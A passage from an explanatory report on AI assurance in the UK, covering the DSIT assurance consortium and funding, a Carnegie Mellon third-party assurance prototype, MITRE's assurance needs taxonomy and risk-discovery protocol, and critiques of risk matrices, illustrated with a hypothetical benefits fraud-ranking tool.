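These rules enforce competence and independence more firmly than a voluntary code can, because a body that breaks them may lose its accreditation. But they apply to a narrow service, and a consultant who carries out a one-off bias audit falls outside them. A certificate would show that the benefits department had an orderly way of managing AI, with people responsible for risks and a process for reviewing them. The auditors would not have to establish whether the ranking was fair to claimants.

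### The consortium

DSIT convened the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, with BCS in the lead and Emma McGuigan, a technologist, as chair. The other members include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, along with two independent experts. The consortium has an initial term of one year and five workstreams, which BCS describes as follows:

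- Skills and competencies: a framework of what assessors should know, drawing on neighbouring fields such as cyber security and internal audit.

- Code of ethics and registration: a voluntary code covering behaviour, independence and accountability, and a way for practitioners to show that they follow it. A professional register is the likely mechanism.

- Information access: a map of what assessors need to see for different kinds of work, as a basis for guidelines for their clients.

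- Data standards and international interoperability: recommendations on which data standards to adopt and how to align the British framework with those of the EU and the US.

- Building the profession: recommendations on growth, on certification versus registration, and on the roles of internal and third-party assessors.

Progress has been slow, and buyers cannot yet use any of this to choose an assessor. In late September 2026, techUK described the code, the skills framework and the access map as still under way, and as of early December the consortium does not appear to have published a finished version of any of them. The consortium is not late, however, because all five sets of results are due by the end of its first year, in mid-2027.

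The consortium's membership also raises a question of independence. techUK leads its Industry Advisory Group, and techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes the group as a way to give companies "building, buying and deploying AI" a voice throughout. Those companies know which requests for information are practical, but assessors will also examine many of them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a core member, provides some balance, but no member specifically represents people such as benefit claimants.

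BCS would go further than the voluntary scheme. It recommends elsewhere that AI practitioners should have to register professionally, and that organisations using AI, including the government, should be independently audited. BCS is a membership body that already registers IT professionals, so it could gain from mandatory registration.

### The innovation fund

The roadmap included an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to identify and manage the risks of highly capable AI. DSIT planned to open the first round in spring 2026, and in January the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) repeated that date.

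The round seems to have been delayed. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), updated in late July, lists the fund as active but mentions no round or awards. In September, techUK was still inviting its members to discuss what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

It is also unclear how much money is left for applicants. In January 2026, DSIT awarded NPL a contract, without a competition, to run a new Centre for AI Measurement from April 2026 to March 2030. The contract is worth £10.5 million before VAT, according to DSIT's official notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026). The centre will research ways of evaluating AI systems and help companies develop and validate assurance tools.

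NPL calls the centre a "cornerstone" of the Innovation Fund, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* treats it as part of the £11 million. If the whole contract came out of the fund, only about £500,000 would remain for everyone else. But Narayan, the AI minister, listed the fund and the centre as separate steps in a written answer in March 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government has not made clear how the two budgets are related.

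Whatever its budget, the centre deals with a real weakness, because even well-qualified assessors cannot compare their results if they measure error or bias in different ways.

### A prototype for third-party assurance

A common measure still has to fit into a complete procedure. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) sets out one in four parts, from the first interview to the final rating. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, wanted it to cover both how an organisation builds a system and the results it gets.

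1. A responsibility matrix shows who should be involved at each stage of a system's life. It lists leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities. The assessor fills in how much responsibility each group has, because this varies from one system to another.

2. An interview protocol contains questions for these groups. An assessor might ask leaders what alternatives to AI they considered, and deployers how they determine who is harmed in practice. The assessor also collects data, code, models and documents.

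3. A maturity matrix divides the life cycle into about 40 subcategories. The assessor rates each one twice, for process and for outcome, as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading.

4. A report template turns these scores into an overall rating from 1 to 4, with recommendations taken from the next level up in the matrix.

If the benefits department had a procedure for switching off the ranking tool but had never tested it, its safeguards would probably count as basic. To reach the intermediate level, the department would need a tested procedure, named people to carry it out and automatic alerts. Two assessors are much more likely to agree if they use these descriptions than if they are told to check for "appropriate safeguards".

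The overall rating depends on the weakest result. If the assessor cannot rate one or more subcategories, the system must receive a 1, which means that the assessor had inadequate access. A single lagging score limits the system to a 2, meaning it fails to meet baseline expectations. A basic score limits it to a 3, and a system earns a 4 only if every score is intermediate or better.

This rule prevents an organisation from hiding a serious failure behind a good average, but it does not account for how much each failure matters. Kim and colleagues deliberately give all subcategories equal weight so that the matrix can apply to any system. A benefits department with no documentation of how it chose its model would get the same score of 2 as one with no plan for dealing with harm to claimants. Impact assessment is one of the subcategories, but its findings do not change the weight of the others.

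Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on two real systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private company, where they interviewed four employees. The other was a tool to help a public agency allocate housing resources, for which they interviewed seven people. Interviews lasted one to two hours. The researchers used the first case to develop the maturity matrix and fill gaps in the questions, so only the second case tested something like the finished version.

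The interviews did reveal problems that testing the model alone could have missed. Managers had pushed for the tagging tool partly to show that the company was doing something with AI, and the team had not adequately consulted the intended users. One employee described it as "building something that no one was asking for". Users received the tool badly, and the company never deployed it. In the housing case, an end-user wanted concrete information about the tool's downstream effects but had no way to get it. Three successive teams had worked on that tool, and some knowledge was lost when they left. Kim and colleagues conclude that assurance is most useful early, when problems are cheaper to fix and the people who made the decisions are still there.

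The tagging project was an easy case, because the company had already abandoned it by the time of the interviews. The housing case is closer to the benefits tool and exposed a weakness in the method. An end-user without a technical background found some questions hard to relate to their work, and doubted that people in need of housing, none of whom the researchers interviewed, would understand them at all.

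Two experts from large financial services companies also reviewed the framework. They considered it comprehensive and easy for experienced assessors to learn, but they had only seen a short presentation and had not used it themselves. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this is preliminary, and say a proper test of effectiveness would be a randomised study over several years to see whether organisations that follow the recommendations have better systems as a result. The pilots also did not show whether separate teams of assessors would reach the same ratings.

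The most serious gap is that the researchers collected no data, performance results or documentation in either pilot. They therefore tested the half of the framework that relies on what people say, but almost none of the half that relies on evidence from the system. Under their own rules, both systems would presumably have received a score of 1 for inadequate access.

### When the client pays and controls access

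If even sympathetic researchers did not get to examine the systems, a commercial assessor may not either. Whoever commissions the assessment can also shape the result before work begins. The benefits department would choose the firm, agree the fee, define the subject matter and decide which records to release. A firm that expected to bid for the next contract would have a reason not to question the department too closely.

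An assessment can be useful even when the client pays for it. Companies pay their own financial auditors, but the law requires many of them to have an audit, accounting standards limit how far they can narrow its scope, and regulators inspect the auditors' work. An organisation that buys AI assurance voluntarily has more freedom, because it can keep an unwelcome report private or commission nothing. Even stronger institutions can fail, as the credit rating agencies did in 2008, when they earned most of their fees from the issuers they rated.

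The proposed remedies deal better with access than with payment. The AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted secure enclaves, protected computing environments in which an evaluator can test a system without removing confidential material. DSIT also suggests transparency standards and government-backed guidelines on what clients should share, though it has promised only to explore ways of implementing the guidelines. These measures would do little about clients that would rather not know what an assessment might find, but they would help those that are willing to be assessed and worried about secrets.

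The lowest rating in the Carnegie Mellon template is a useful addition, because an assessor who could not see the training data would have to report that instead of quietly assessing something else. But its value depends on the report being published, because a department that could keep the report private would lose little by withholding the data.

The consortium's code of ethics could address conflicts of interest over payment by requiring assessors to disclose them or turn down compromising work. As long as the code is voluntary, though, firms can operate without adopting it. Accreditation is stricter, but the client still chooses among the accredited firms and pays them. To end this dependence on the client, a regulator would have to appoint the assessor or fund the work through a levy, and the roadmap proposes neither.

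Pressure may come from elsewhere in the market. According to techUK, investors now ask for assurance evidence before they commit money, insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and buyers increasingly write AI governance into contracts. These groups can lose money if an assessor is too lenient, so they have reason to insist on a strict one. A benefits department has no investors, and its claimants cannot switch to another provider, so the demand for an independent assessor of its systems would have to come from Parliament, a regulator or the courts.

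## MITRE's eleven categories of assurance need

An assessor who starts from the UK's five principles still has to decide which specific properties the benefits tool needs. The AI Assurance Landscape from MITRE, an American research non-profit, is a more detailed list that sorts 66 needs into 11 categories, with a glossary that defines each of them. It represents MITRE's views, not official government policy.

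Ward, Stanley and colleagues (2024) say they built *The AI Assurance Landscape (v1.0)* because the field had no common vocabulary. They cite earlier work that identified more than 50 frameworks and over 500 reports on AI assurance. In the frameworks they examined, the same word could have different meanings, and some definitions were circular. A developer and a claimant might both ask for an "accountable" tool but want different things. Ward and colleagues also cite a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, which found that Britain and the United States needed a common vocabulary to work together on tools for trustworthy AI. *Glossary of Terms* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, likewise describes the work of defining AI policy terms as "ongoing and fluid".

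MITRE intends the Landscape to supplement an organisation's own framework. MITRE's assessors use the list and glossary to prompt discussion in interviews. The interviews follow a protocol for ranking needs by risk, meaning how severe and how likely the impacts would be if a need went unmet. Ward, Stanley and colleagues describe the protocol in *Risk Discovery Protocol for AI Assurance (v1.0)* (2024).

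### How MITRE built the list

The researchers worked from existing documents:

1. They found about 50 documents that contained a scheme for AI assurance, and picked out the 10 most comprehensive.

2. They drew up a first list of concepts from two of the ten. One was *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), in which Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard University reviewed 36 sets of AI principles, identified 47 separate principles and grouped them under eight themes. The other was NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

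3. Where a document ran two ideas together, such as security and resilience, they split them. Where several documents had different names for one idea, they merged them. They then added concepts from the other eight documents in the same way.

4. They wrote a definition of each concept and checked it against technical standards, academic literature or ordinary usage. Then they looked for themes in the list, which became the categories.

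5. AI experts reviewed the draft, and MITRE tried it out with some of the people who might use it. Finally, the researchers sampled the remaining documents at random until nothing they read required another change.

The random sampling is a decent check for obvious gaps in the list. The categories are harder to judge, because Ward and colleagues do not report how many people took part in the pilot tests, what they objected to, or whether a second team would have sorted the concepts the same way. The ten main sources also lean heavily towards the US government, including the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. CDEI's 2021 roadmap and the accounting standard ISAE 3000 appear only in the wider list.

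### The categories and their needs

| Category | MITRE's definition, shortened in places | Specific needs |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity enabled | Satisfies expectations for technical and scientific integrity | Interoperable; reliable; data integrity and quality; model or system integrity; scientific and engineering integrity; sustainable; transparent |
| Effective | Achieves the intended or desired outcomes | Accurate; adaptive; goal-driven; reliable; resilient; robust; collaboration and communication |
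| Secure | Resists unauthorised activities | Availability; confidentiality; integrity of information; fewer threats and vulnerabilities; resilient |
| Governable | Has policies, rules and processes for suitable oversight within and between organisations | Compliance; legally responsible; oversight and regulation; protection of system assets; reduced liability; transparent |
| Safe | Does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment | Reduced harm; reliable; resilient |
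| Accountable | Is answerable for working properly, both to the people it empowers and to those it affects, with a duty to fix known deficiencies | Auditable; responsible; feedback and redress; traceable; transparent |
| Private | Safeguards the collection and use of information to preserve autonomy and dignity | Confidentiality; consent; data protection; transparent |
| Interpretable | Makes processes and outputs apparent and meaningful for the system's purposes | Clear; comprehensible; explainable; justifiable; collaboration and communication; transparent |
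| Equitable | Addresses disparities in use and outcomes between individuals and groups | Accessible; inclusive; non-discriminatory; participatory; transparent; unbiased |
| Human empowered | Makes use of human capabilities and helps people pursue their goals | Goal-driven; responsive; collaboration and communication; human awareness; human control; human judgement; human-machine teaming; usable |
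| Civil | Follows social norms and serves the public good | Workforce development; environmentally responsible; fair; goal-driven; participatory; human values, rights and ethics; less misinformation; sustainable; transparent |

The glossary doesn't set thresholds for meeting each need. For example, it defines "accurate" as having results close to the true values, but the assessor has to decide how close is close enough. The evidence suggested below for the benefits tool is therefore only one way of showing that the tool meets each need.

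### Evidence that the tool is accountable

A computer program cannot answer to anyone, so in practice most of these needs fall on the department and its supplier.

- Auditable: somebody can review the system at intervals, assess its impacts and get the information needed to judge whether it meets its requirements. The department could keep every score along with the data and model version behind it. An assessor could then pick a few claims from eight months ago and ask for the complete records. A written audit policy would be much weaker evidence, since it wouldn't show that the records exist.

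- Responsible: decisions about building and using the system match its intended aims and values, and the people who make them recognise its influence on others. Evidence might include dated minutes showing why the department wanted the tool, what alternatives it rejected and who approved the launch. This is probably the hardest of the five to assess, because a department can write a persuasive account of its values afterwards.

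- Feedback and redress: everyone with a stake in the system, including people it might affect, can raise concerns and seek a remedy. MITRE's examples are reporting problems, appealing against outcomes and opting out. A fraud tool can hardly let people opt out, so appeals matter more. The assessor would want to know how many claimants appealed, how long they waited, how many got their payments back and whether the department corrected the tool as a result.

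- Traceable: people can follow processes and outcomes back to their causes, which may be numerous and interact in complicated ways. The assessor could take 20 wrongly stopped payments and try to trace each one through the caseworker's decision and the tool's score to the original data. If 12 of them came from the same out-of-date address file, the department would know what to fix.

- Transparent: stakeholders, including affected communities, have suitable access to information about the values, choices and intentions behind the system. The department might publish its reasons for using the tool and how many honest claimants it is prepared to inconvenience in order to catch one fraudulent claim. A technical description of the model would not be enough.

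The department's need to identify who is legally at fault when the tool causes harm falls under "legally responsible" in MITRE's governable category. It is not one of the five needs in the accountable category, so an assessor who looked only there could miss it.

### Evidence that the tool is interpretable

- Clear: people can easily fit the system's processes and outputs into their work. The assessor could watch caseworkers use the ranking and note whether they misread it, for instance by taking a score of 80 to mean an 80% chance of fraud.

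- Comprehensible: users can ask for enough background, such as the system's goals, inputs, assumptions and limits, to form an accurate picture of how it behaves. One test would be to show caseworkers some unfamiliar claims and ask where the tool would rank them, or when they would distrust it. If the training data contained few self-employed people, caseworkers ought to be more cautious about those claims.

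- Explainable: the system can provide a description of how or why it produced an output, with supporting evidence, and the description must capture what actually led to the result. A plausible story is therefore not enough. If the explanation is that a recent change of address raised a claim's rank, testers could remove the change from a copy of the claim and check whether the rank falls.

- Justifiable: there is a good enough reason for the outcome, perhaps a moral one, to withstand scrutiny. It need not explain what caused the outcome. The address example could pass the test for explainability and fail this one, because people fleeing domestic abuse may move often and the department would struggle to defend singling them out. Evidence might be a written rationale for each important input, which lawyers and claimants' representatives had been able to challenge.

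- Collaboration and communication: people at different levels and in different units share enough understanding to see the whole picture. The assessor could ask caseworkers, their managers and fraud investigators separately what a high rank means, and compare the answers.

- Transparent: stakeholders have suitable access to the information they require about processes and outputs. The department could list what each group needs to know and check that they can get it. "Suitable" is as vague here as "appropriate" is in the UK's transparency principle.

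The traceable and explainable categories overlap, since both involve working back from a result to its causes. The most useful difference is probably that an explanation covers the tool's output, while tracing can also cover the data supplier's mistake and the caseworker's failure to notice it.

### Interpretable but not accountable, and the reverse

Suppose the tool shows caseworkers the three details that raised a claim's rank the most, and tests confirm that these explanations are correct. A caseworker can tell a claimant that her employer's payroll record does not match her own statement. The payroll record is wrong, but the department has no appeals procedure, deletes its logs every month and has put nobody in charge of correcting data. The tool is interpretable but not accountable, because the claimant knows why she lost her money but has no way to get it back.

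A tool can be largely accountable even if its model is too complex for anyone to explain an individual score. Suppose the department uses such a tool but keeps complete records, admits outside auditors, publishes its aims and restores payments within five days of a successful appeal. The auditors discover that the tool flags disabled claimants twice as often as others without finding more fraud among them, and the department has to withdraw it until the problem is fixed.

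The second case is less clear because a model that nobody can explain is also harder to trace. The department could show which data and which model version produced a score, but perhaps not how the model turned the data into that score. Accountability without any openness would be even harder to imagine. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its framework, treats transparency as a precondition for accountability.

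### Three ways to group the same ideas

Ward and colleagues compare their categories with Fjeld and colleagues' eight themes and NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Brackets in the table mark matches they consider implied rather than explicit.

| MITRE category | Fjeld and colleagues' theme | NIST characteristic |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity enabled | (Professional responsibility) | (Valid and reliable) |
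| Effective | (Professional responsibility) | (Valid and reliable) |
| Secure | Safety and security | Secure and resilient |
| Governable | (Accountability; professional responsibility) | None, but NIST has a separate "govern" function |
| Safe | Safety and security | Safe |
| Accountable | Accountability | Accountable and transparent |
| Private | Privacy | Privacy-enhanced |
| Interpretable | Transparency and explainability | Explainable and interpretable |
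| Equitable | Fairness and non-discrimination | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Human empowered | (Human control of technology) | (Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable) |
| Civil | (Promotion of human values) | (Fair, with harmful bias managed) |

The two older schemes differ most in how they treat technical quality. NIST treats "valid and reliable" as the base for the other characteristics. Fjeld and colleagues have no such theme because they were reviewing statements of ethical principle; they place accuracy under professional responsibility. MITRE gives technical quality two categories of its own.

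Frameworks differ even more in how they classify transparency. Fjeld and colleagues pair it with explainability, and NIST pairs it with accountability. NIST also distinguishes transparency, which can show what happened in a system, from explainability, which can show how the system reached a decision, and interpretability, which can show why it reached that decision and what the result means to the user. In MITRE's scheme, explainability is part of interpretability. Two assessors could therefore both report that the benefits tool was "interpretable" after examining different things.

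Individual needs don't always match the same parts of other frameworks as their categories do. In Ward and colleagues' comparison, "auditable" corresponds to NIST's "valid and reliable" rather than to "accountable and transparent". Redress is spread across three of Fjeld and colleagues' themes: accountability, human control and privacy. "Responsive", which means that people can promptly question the system and get answers about it, has no counterpart in either scheme. The UK puts accountability and governance in one principle, and contestability and redress in another.

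These differences affect how an organisation divides up the work. If the benefits department gave each NIST characteristic to a separate team, one team would publish information about the tool and another would explain its scores to caseworkers. Under Fjeld and colleagues' themes, a single team would do both. Under MITRE's categories, seven teams would share responsibility for transparency, and they could easily duplicate work or assume that another team was doing it.

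No grouping is generally accepted. The OCC (2026), which regulates US national banks, has a 16-component framework for examining how banks use AI. It groups accountability with governance, auditability with documentation, and transparency with reporting, whereas MITRE treats all three as part of being accountable. MITRE's own groupings also vary. Slides from its assurance laboratory (MITRE, 2024) present "robust" and "reliable" as main headings alongside "safe", and refer to "many lenses for AI assurance".

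A bank examiner and a military engineer have different jobs, and Ward and colleagues accept that organisations may have good reasons to keep their own terms. Different headings do little harm as long as each specific need means the same thing wherever it appears. MITRE's list should therefore be judged mainly on how well it separates one need from another.

### Are the 66 needs unique?

MITRE set out to collect "unique and specific needs" and to separate ideas that other frameworks had treated as one. The glossary has 66 entries but only 50 different labels, because seven labels appear in more than one category. "Transparent" appears in seven categories, "reliable", "resilient", "goal-driven" and "support collaboration and communication" in three each, and "sustainable" and "participatory" in two each. These seven labels account for 23 of the 66 entries.

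The number of labels falls to 49 if "ensure confidentiality" and "enable confidentiality" count as one. They probably should, because the glossary lists "ensure" under secure and "enable" under private, while the comparison with other frameworks reverses them.

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that needs recur across categories in "a few instances". They give each recurring need a general definition and add a qualifier for each category. The general definition of "transparent" is that a system's functions, operations and outcomes can be made explicit. In the private category, the qualifier is that people know how the system processes their data and what the risks are. In the equitable category, it is that any differences in the treatment of individuals and groups are clearly communicated.

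The defence works in this example because the benefits department could send every claimant a clear privacy notice and never disclose that the tool flags disabled people more often. It would then meet one need and fail the other. An assessor would also require different evidence for each, so the needs are separate even though they have the same name.

Other qualifiers add little. The general definition of "reliable" is that a system performs as required without failure, and the qualifier under "effective" is that it consistently performs as expected. The "participatory" entry under "equitable" concerns marginalised communities, while the one under "civil" concerns affected communities. For a benefits tool, these would be largely the same people, and one well-run claimants' panel might satisfy both entries.

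MITRE also ignores its own qualifiers when it compares frameworks. All seven "transparent" entries list the same matching themes from Fjeld and colleagues and the same matches from NIST. If these were seven different needs, at least some of the matches ought to differ.

So the qualifiers solve part of the problem, but only for people who read them. A manager who says that transparency is the department's top priority has not identified a need, and a spreadsheet that records only the labels would merge all seven. Anyone who counted needs to decide where to spend money would also give transparency seven times the weight of accuracy, which appears once. More specific names, such as "notice of data use" and "disclosure of group differences", would avoid most of these problems. NIST takes a simpler approach and shows accountability and transparency once, as a characteristic that relates to all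 the others. But this makes it easier for an organisation to publish one general statement and do nothing more.

Some of MITRE's distinctions are useful, such as those among "unbiased", "non-discriminatory" and "fair". A system is unbiased if its developers have found and reduced any systematic preference for or against a group that comes from the data or model. It is non-discriminatory if similar people get similar results and protected characteristics, such as disability, do not cause significant differences. It is fair if it benefits society as a whole and does not add to social imbalances. A benefits tool could meet the first two definitions and still be unfair in MITRE's sense if the department used it to pursue small overpayments to poor claimants while ignoring larger frauds elsewhere.

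### The age of the list

MITRE dated the Landscape September 2024 and released it online in May 2025, according to *Jeff Stanley*, MITRE's staff profile of one of its writers. The researchers collected most of the material in early to mid-2023, and their list has no frameworks from after that year. For example, they had the 2021 proposal for the European AI Act but not the version that became law in 2024. Some glossary definitions are more recent.

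MITRE planned to add newer frameworks in future versions, but in January 2026 its website still offered Ward and colleagues' version 1.0, and no later version appears to have followed. The lack of an update matters little for ranking tools of the kind that governments were already using in 2023, but more for AI agents that send messages or make purchases on someone's behalf. "Support human control" would cover the ability to stop such an agent, but none of the listed needs specifically covers limits on which accounts it may use.

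Newer guidance has not solved the original problem of too many overlapping documents. Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026) warn in *Operationalizing AI Guidance* that useful techniques for organisations adopting AI can still easily get lost among everything else researchers produce.

NIST's framework, one of MITRE's two starting points, is also about to change. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, and the revision was still under way in August 2026. MITRE's list includes needs on misinformation, the environment and inclusion. MITRE does not have to drop them, but parts of its comparison may soon refer to NIST passages that no longer exist.

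## MITRE's protocol for ranking needs by their impacts

Few organisations could collect evidence on all 66 of MITRE's needs at once, so most must choose which to address first. Ward and colleagues designed the Risk Discovery Protocol, an interview for ranking needs by risk, to help them choose.

MITRE's AI Assurance and Discovery Lab uses the protocol as its first step with a new client. The client spends 15 to 30 minutes answering written questions, then up to six hours in interviews on two separate days. For the benefits tool, the client would probably be the official in charge of the project, who could bring colleagues.

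### The four phases

In the first phase, "understand", the client tells the assessor what problem the system is meant to solve, what type of AI it uses, how far along development is, what the steps in the workflow are, where people are involved, and what should happen if everything goes right. The assessor repeats the main answers back so that the client can correct them. The result is a short description of the system, which for the benefits tool might have four steps: the tool scores a claim, a caseworker sees the ranking, the caseworker reviews the claim, and the department pays or withholds the money.

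In the "identify" phase, the assessor asks which needs concern the client most and why, and files each reason under one of seven headings. The reason might be direct observation, official policy or "tradition", meaning that people have always done it that way. The headings are worth recording because a concern based on 30 complaints deserves more weight than one based on habit. The assessor also asks which concerns the client has already dealt with and which might emerge as use of the system grows. At this stage, the list is still in the client's own words.

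The assessor and client then begin the "discover" phase by translating the list into MITRE's vocabulary. If the official has said that staff must be able to justify a flag, the assessor and client must decide whether that means "explainable", "justifiable" or both. The assessor goes through all eleven categories and asks about needs the client has not mentioned. An official worried about accuracy might not think about redress until they reach the "accountable" category. The assessor can also present up to three similar systems from a library of past cases, although the library was only planned when Ward and colleagues wrote their guide. This phase produces a longer list, with a reason for every need.

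In the last phase, "prioritize", the client cuts the list to about six needs, rates the risk of leaving each one unmet, and ranks them. The client can skip the cut if there are fewer than ten needs. The assessor then writes a report that describes the system, explains the ratings and recommends what to do about the most important needs.

The cut is itself risky because it happens before anyone has rated an impact. Ward and colleagues encourage the client to consider the effects of leaving a need unmet, but also its urgency, its trade-offs with other needs, and whether there are resources to meet it. The client could therefore drop a need because it would be expensive to meet. The client also ranks needs by their importance at the current stage of development. An appeals procedure matters little while the benefits tool is running on old claims in a test environment, so the department might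 drop redress at this point. The assessor later asks how priorities will change once the system is in use, but only about the needs the client kept.

### The risk card

The assessor can record the ratings for each remaining need on a card. If the benefits tool were already in use and caseworkers could not see why it had flagged a claim, one card might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Category and need | Interpretable: explainable |
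| Worst credible impact | If the tool wrongly flags a claim and the caseworker cannot see why, then the mistake goes uncorrected and the claimant loses their home |
| Severity | High, because the harm is major and lasting |
| Likelihood | High, because the department expects about 40 cases a year |
| Risk | High |
| Acceptable risk | Low |

The assessor reads the risk off a matrix, but the client supplies every other rating, including the acceptable risk, or risk tolerance. The department would therefore decide how much harm to claimants was acceptable, and the protocol does not require anyone to ask the claimants.

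The client's tolerance for risk has a large effect on the final order. Ward and colleagues recommend starting with the needs whose risk exceeds the acceptable level by the most, so a high risk can rank below a moderate one that the client finds less acceptable. The client can rearrange the list afterwards.

The card has room for only one impact, the worst credible one, which may not carry the most risk. For example, poor explanations might lead to a very rare catastrophe and also to serious trouble for hundreds of people every year. An assessor who followed the instructions would rate the catastrophe, and because it is so rare, the need could get a lower risk rating than if the assessor had rated the more frequent trouble.

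The client rates each need for the system "as is" and then considers what would change at deployment. If the benefits tool were still in testing, the worst credible impact of poor explanations might be a few wasted weeks of caseworkers' time. Once the tool was in use, someone could lose their home, and the need for good explanations might move from the bottom of the list to the top. A system already in use needs only one set of ratings.

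### The scales and the matrix

The client uses the severity scale and one of two likelihood scales. The assessor then discards the other likelihood scale.

| Rating | Severity | Likelihood per year | Likelihood per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Multiple severe or catastrophic impacts | More than 100 times | Once per use |
| High | Severe or catastrophic impacts | 10 to 100 times | Between once per use and once in 10 uses |
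| Moderate | Serious impacts | 1 to 10 times | Between once in 10 and once in 100 uses |
| Low | Limited impacts | Less than once a year, but more than once in 10 years | Between once in 100 and once in 1,000 uses |
| Very low | Negligible impacts | Less than once in 10 years | Less than once in 1,000 uses |

MITRE adapted the severity scale and the yearly scale from NIST's 2012 information security publication, *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30). NIST offers its scales as a starting point for organisations to adjust. Its table for errors and accidents gives only yearly frequencies, so the per-use scale appears to be MITRE's addition.

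The matrix for combining the two ratings also comes from NIST:

| Severity | Likelihood high or very high | Likelihood moderate | Likelihood low | Likelihood very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Very high | High | Moderate | Low |
| High | High | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Very low |
| Low | Low | Low | Low | Very low |
| Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low |

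High and very high likelihoods share a column because they always give the same risk. On the yearly scale, a harm that affects 11 claimants a year therefore gets the same risk rating as an equally severe one that affects 11,000. The risk is also never higher than the severity. If the tool delayed payment on all 20,000 claims a year by a day and the official considered a day's delay a minor harm, the risk would still be low.

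### How the choice of scale changes the priority

Suppose 1 claim in 500 ends in severe harm because nobody can explain a flag. With 20,000 claims a year, that is 40 cases a year. On the yearly scale, the likelihood is high because 40 falls between 10 and 100. On the per-use scale, with each claim counting as one use, the likelihood is low because 1 in 500 falls between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Severity is high either way, so the matrix rates the same 40 cases as high risk on the yearly scale and low risk on the per-use scale.

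Ward and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They warn that clients who chose different scales cannot compare their risk levels, and that the level of risk a client accepts may also depend on the scale. But they expect the order of priorities to be similar across scales, though perhaps not identical, because each client uses the same scale for every need.

That expectation can be wrong when one harm is severe but rare and another is milder but common. The official might also worry about whether the tool is "clear", meaning that caseworkers can easily fit its output into their work. If caseworkers misread the scores, 1 claimant in 20 might wait several weeks for money. This serious harm would have a severity of "moderate" and happen 1,000 times a year.

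| | Explainable | Clear |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | High | Moderate |
| Frequency | 1 in 500 claims, or 40 a year | 1 in 20 claims, or 1,000 a year |
| Likelihood on the yearly scale | High | Very high |
| Risk on the yearly scale | High | Moderate |
| Likelihood on the per-use scale | Low | Moderate |
| Risk on the per-use scale | Low | Moderate |

If the department accepted only a low risk for either need, explainability would come first on the yearly scale. On the per-use scale, clarity would come first because explainability would already be within the acceptable level. The client chooses the scale, and assessors are instructed to encourage whichever one makes most sense to the client. An official could therefore choose the per-use scale in order to launch quickly.

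Even the word "use" is open to interpretation. If the tool ranked a week's claims in one batch, each use would cover about 385 claims, and the department could expect about three severe harms for every four uses. The likelihood on the per-use scale would rise from low to high, even though the tool and the number of people harmed stayed the same.

The severity rating is just as uncertain. MITRE describes high severity as major damage, loss or harm, which could reasonably include losing a home. NIST's fuller description of the same level refers to death or life-threatening injury when individuals are harmed, so an eviction would fit better under moderate. But 40 evictions are "multiple" severe impacts, which might justify a rating of very high. An assessor who chose that rating would count the number of victims twice, under severity and under likelihood.

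The yearly scale seems better for a government system that handles thousands of cases, because it reflects how many people get hurt. The per-use scale is closer to the risk that one claimant faces. It would be safer to write "40 cases a year, or 1 claim in 500" on the card than to keep a label from only one scale.

### The case against risk matrices

Many of these problems affect risk matrices in general. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, concluded from their mathematical properties that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare less than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can give two very different risks the same rating, or give the smaller risk the higher rating. Matrices do worst when severe harms are rare and mild ones are common, and decisions can then be worse than random. A benefits tool could easily have that pattern of harms. Cox advised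 using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind them.

In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) recounts one of Cox's examples, which compares two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably count as frequent, and the larger spill would get the higher rating because each incident is worse. But the smaller leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the other.

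Krisper lists 24 problems with risk matrices and would abandon them. A basic one is that labels such as "low" and "moderate" show only an order, so arithmetic on them has no clear meaning. MITRE's report template uses such arithmetic when it counts a risk of "low to moderate" as 4 and a tolerance of "very low to low" as 2, which puts the risk 2 above the acceptable level. There is no reason to think this gap represents as much harm as a gap of 2 elsewhere on the scale.

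Krisper also describes a problem in car safety that is similar to the two-scale problem. Engineers can rate exposure to a hazard by how often it arises or by the share of operating time it takes up, and switching between these measures could change the score entirely. In a borderline case, a lower score can halve the work of developing the product.

Ratings also depend on how finely an assessor divides the risks. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) points out that a more detailed description produces more risks, each with a lower rating. If the department split its 40 severe cases a year equally among five groups of claimants, each group would have eight, and the likelihood and risk ratings for each would fall from high to moderate. The same review still strongly recommends matrices to AI companies, partly because they are easy to use and allow comparisons between types of risk.

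### Would different assessors agree?

In *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, Murphy and Matthews (2026) are more concerned about the people who supply the ratings. Teams that build AI systems have reasons to describe risks as manageable, since a high rating may delay a launch or require more spending. Murphy and Matthews propose replacing intuitive ratings with 64 factors that an assessor can observe. To judge the likelihood of bias, for example, the assessor would check whether anyone had tested for it and whether similar incidents had happened. Under their rule of thumb, each relevant factor raises a rating by one level.

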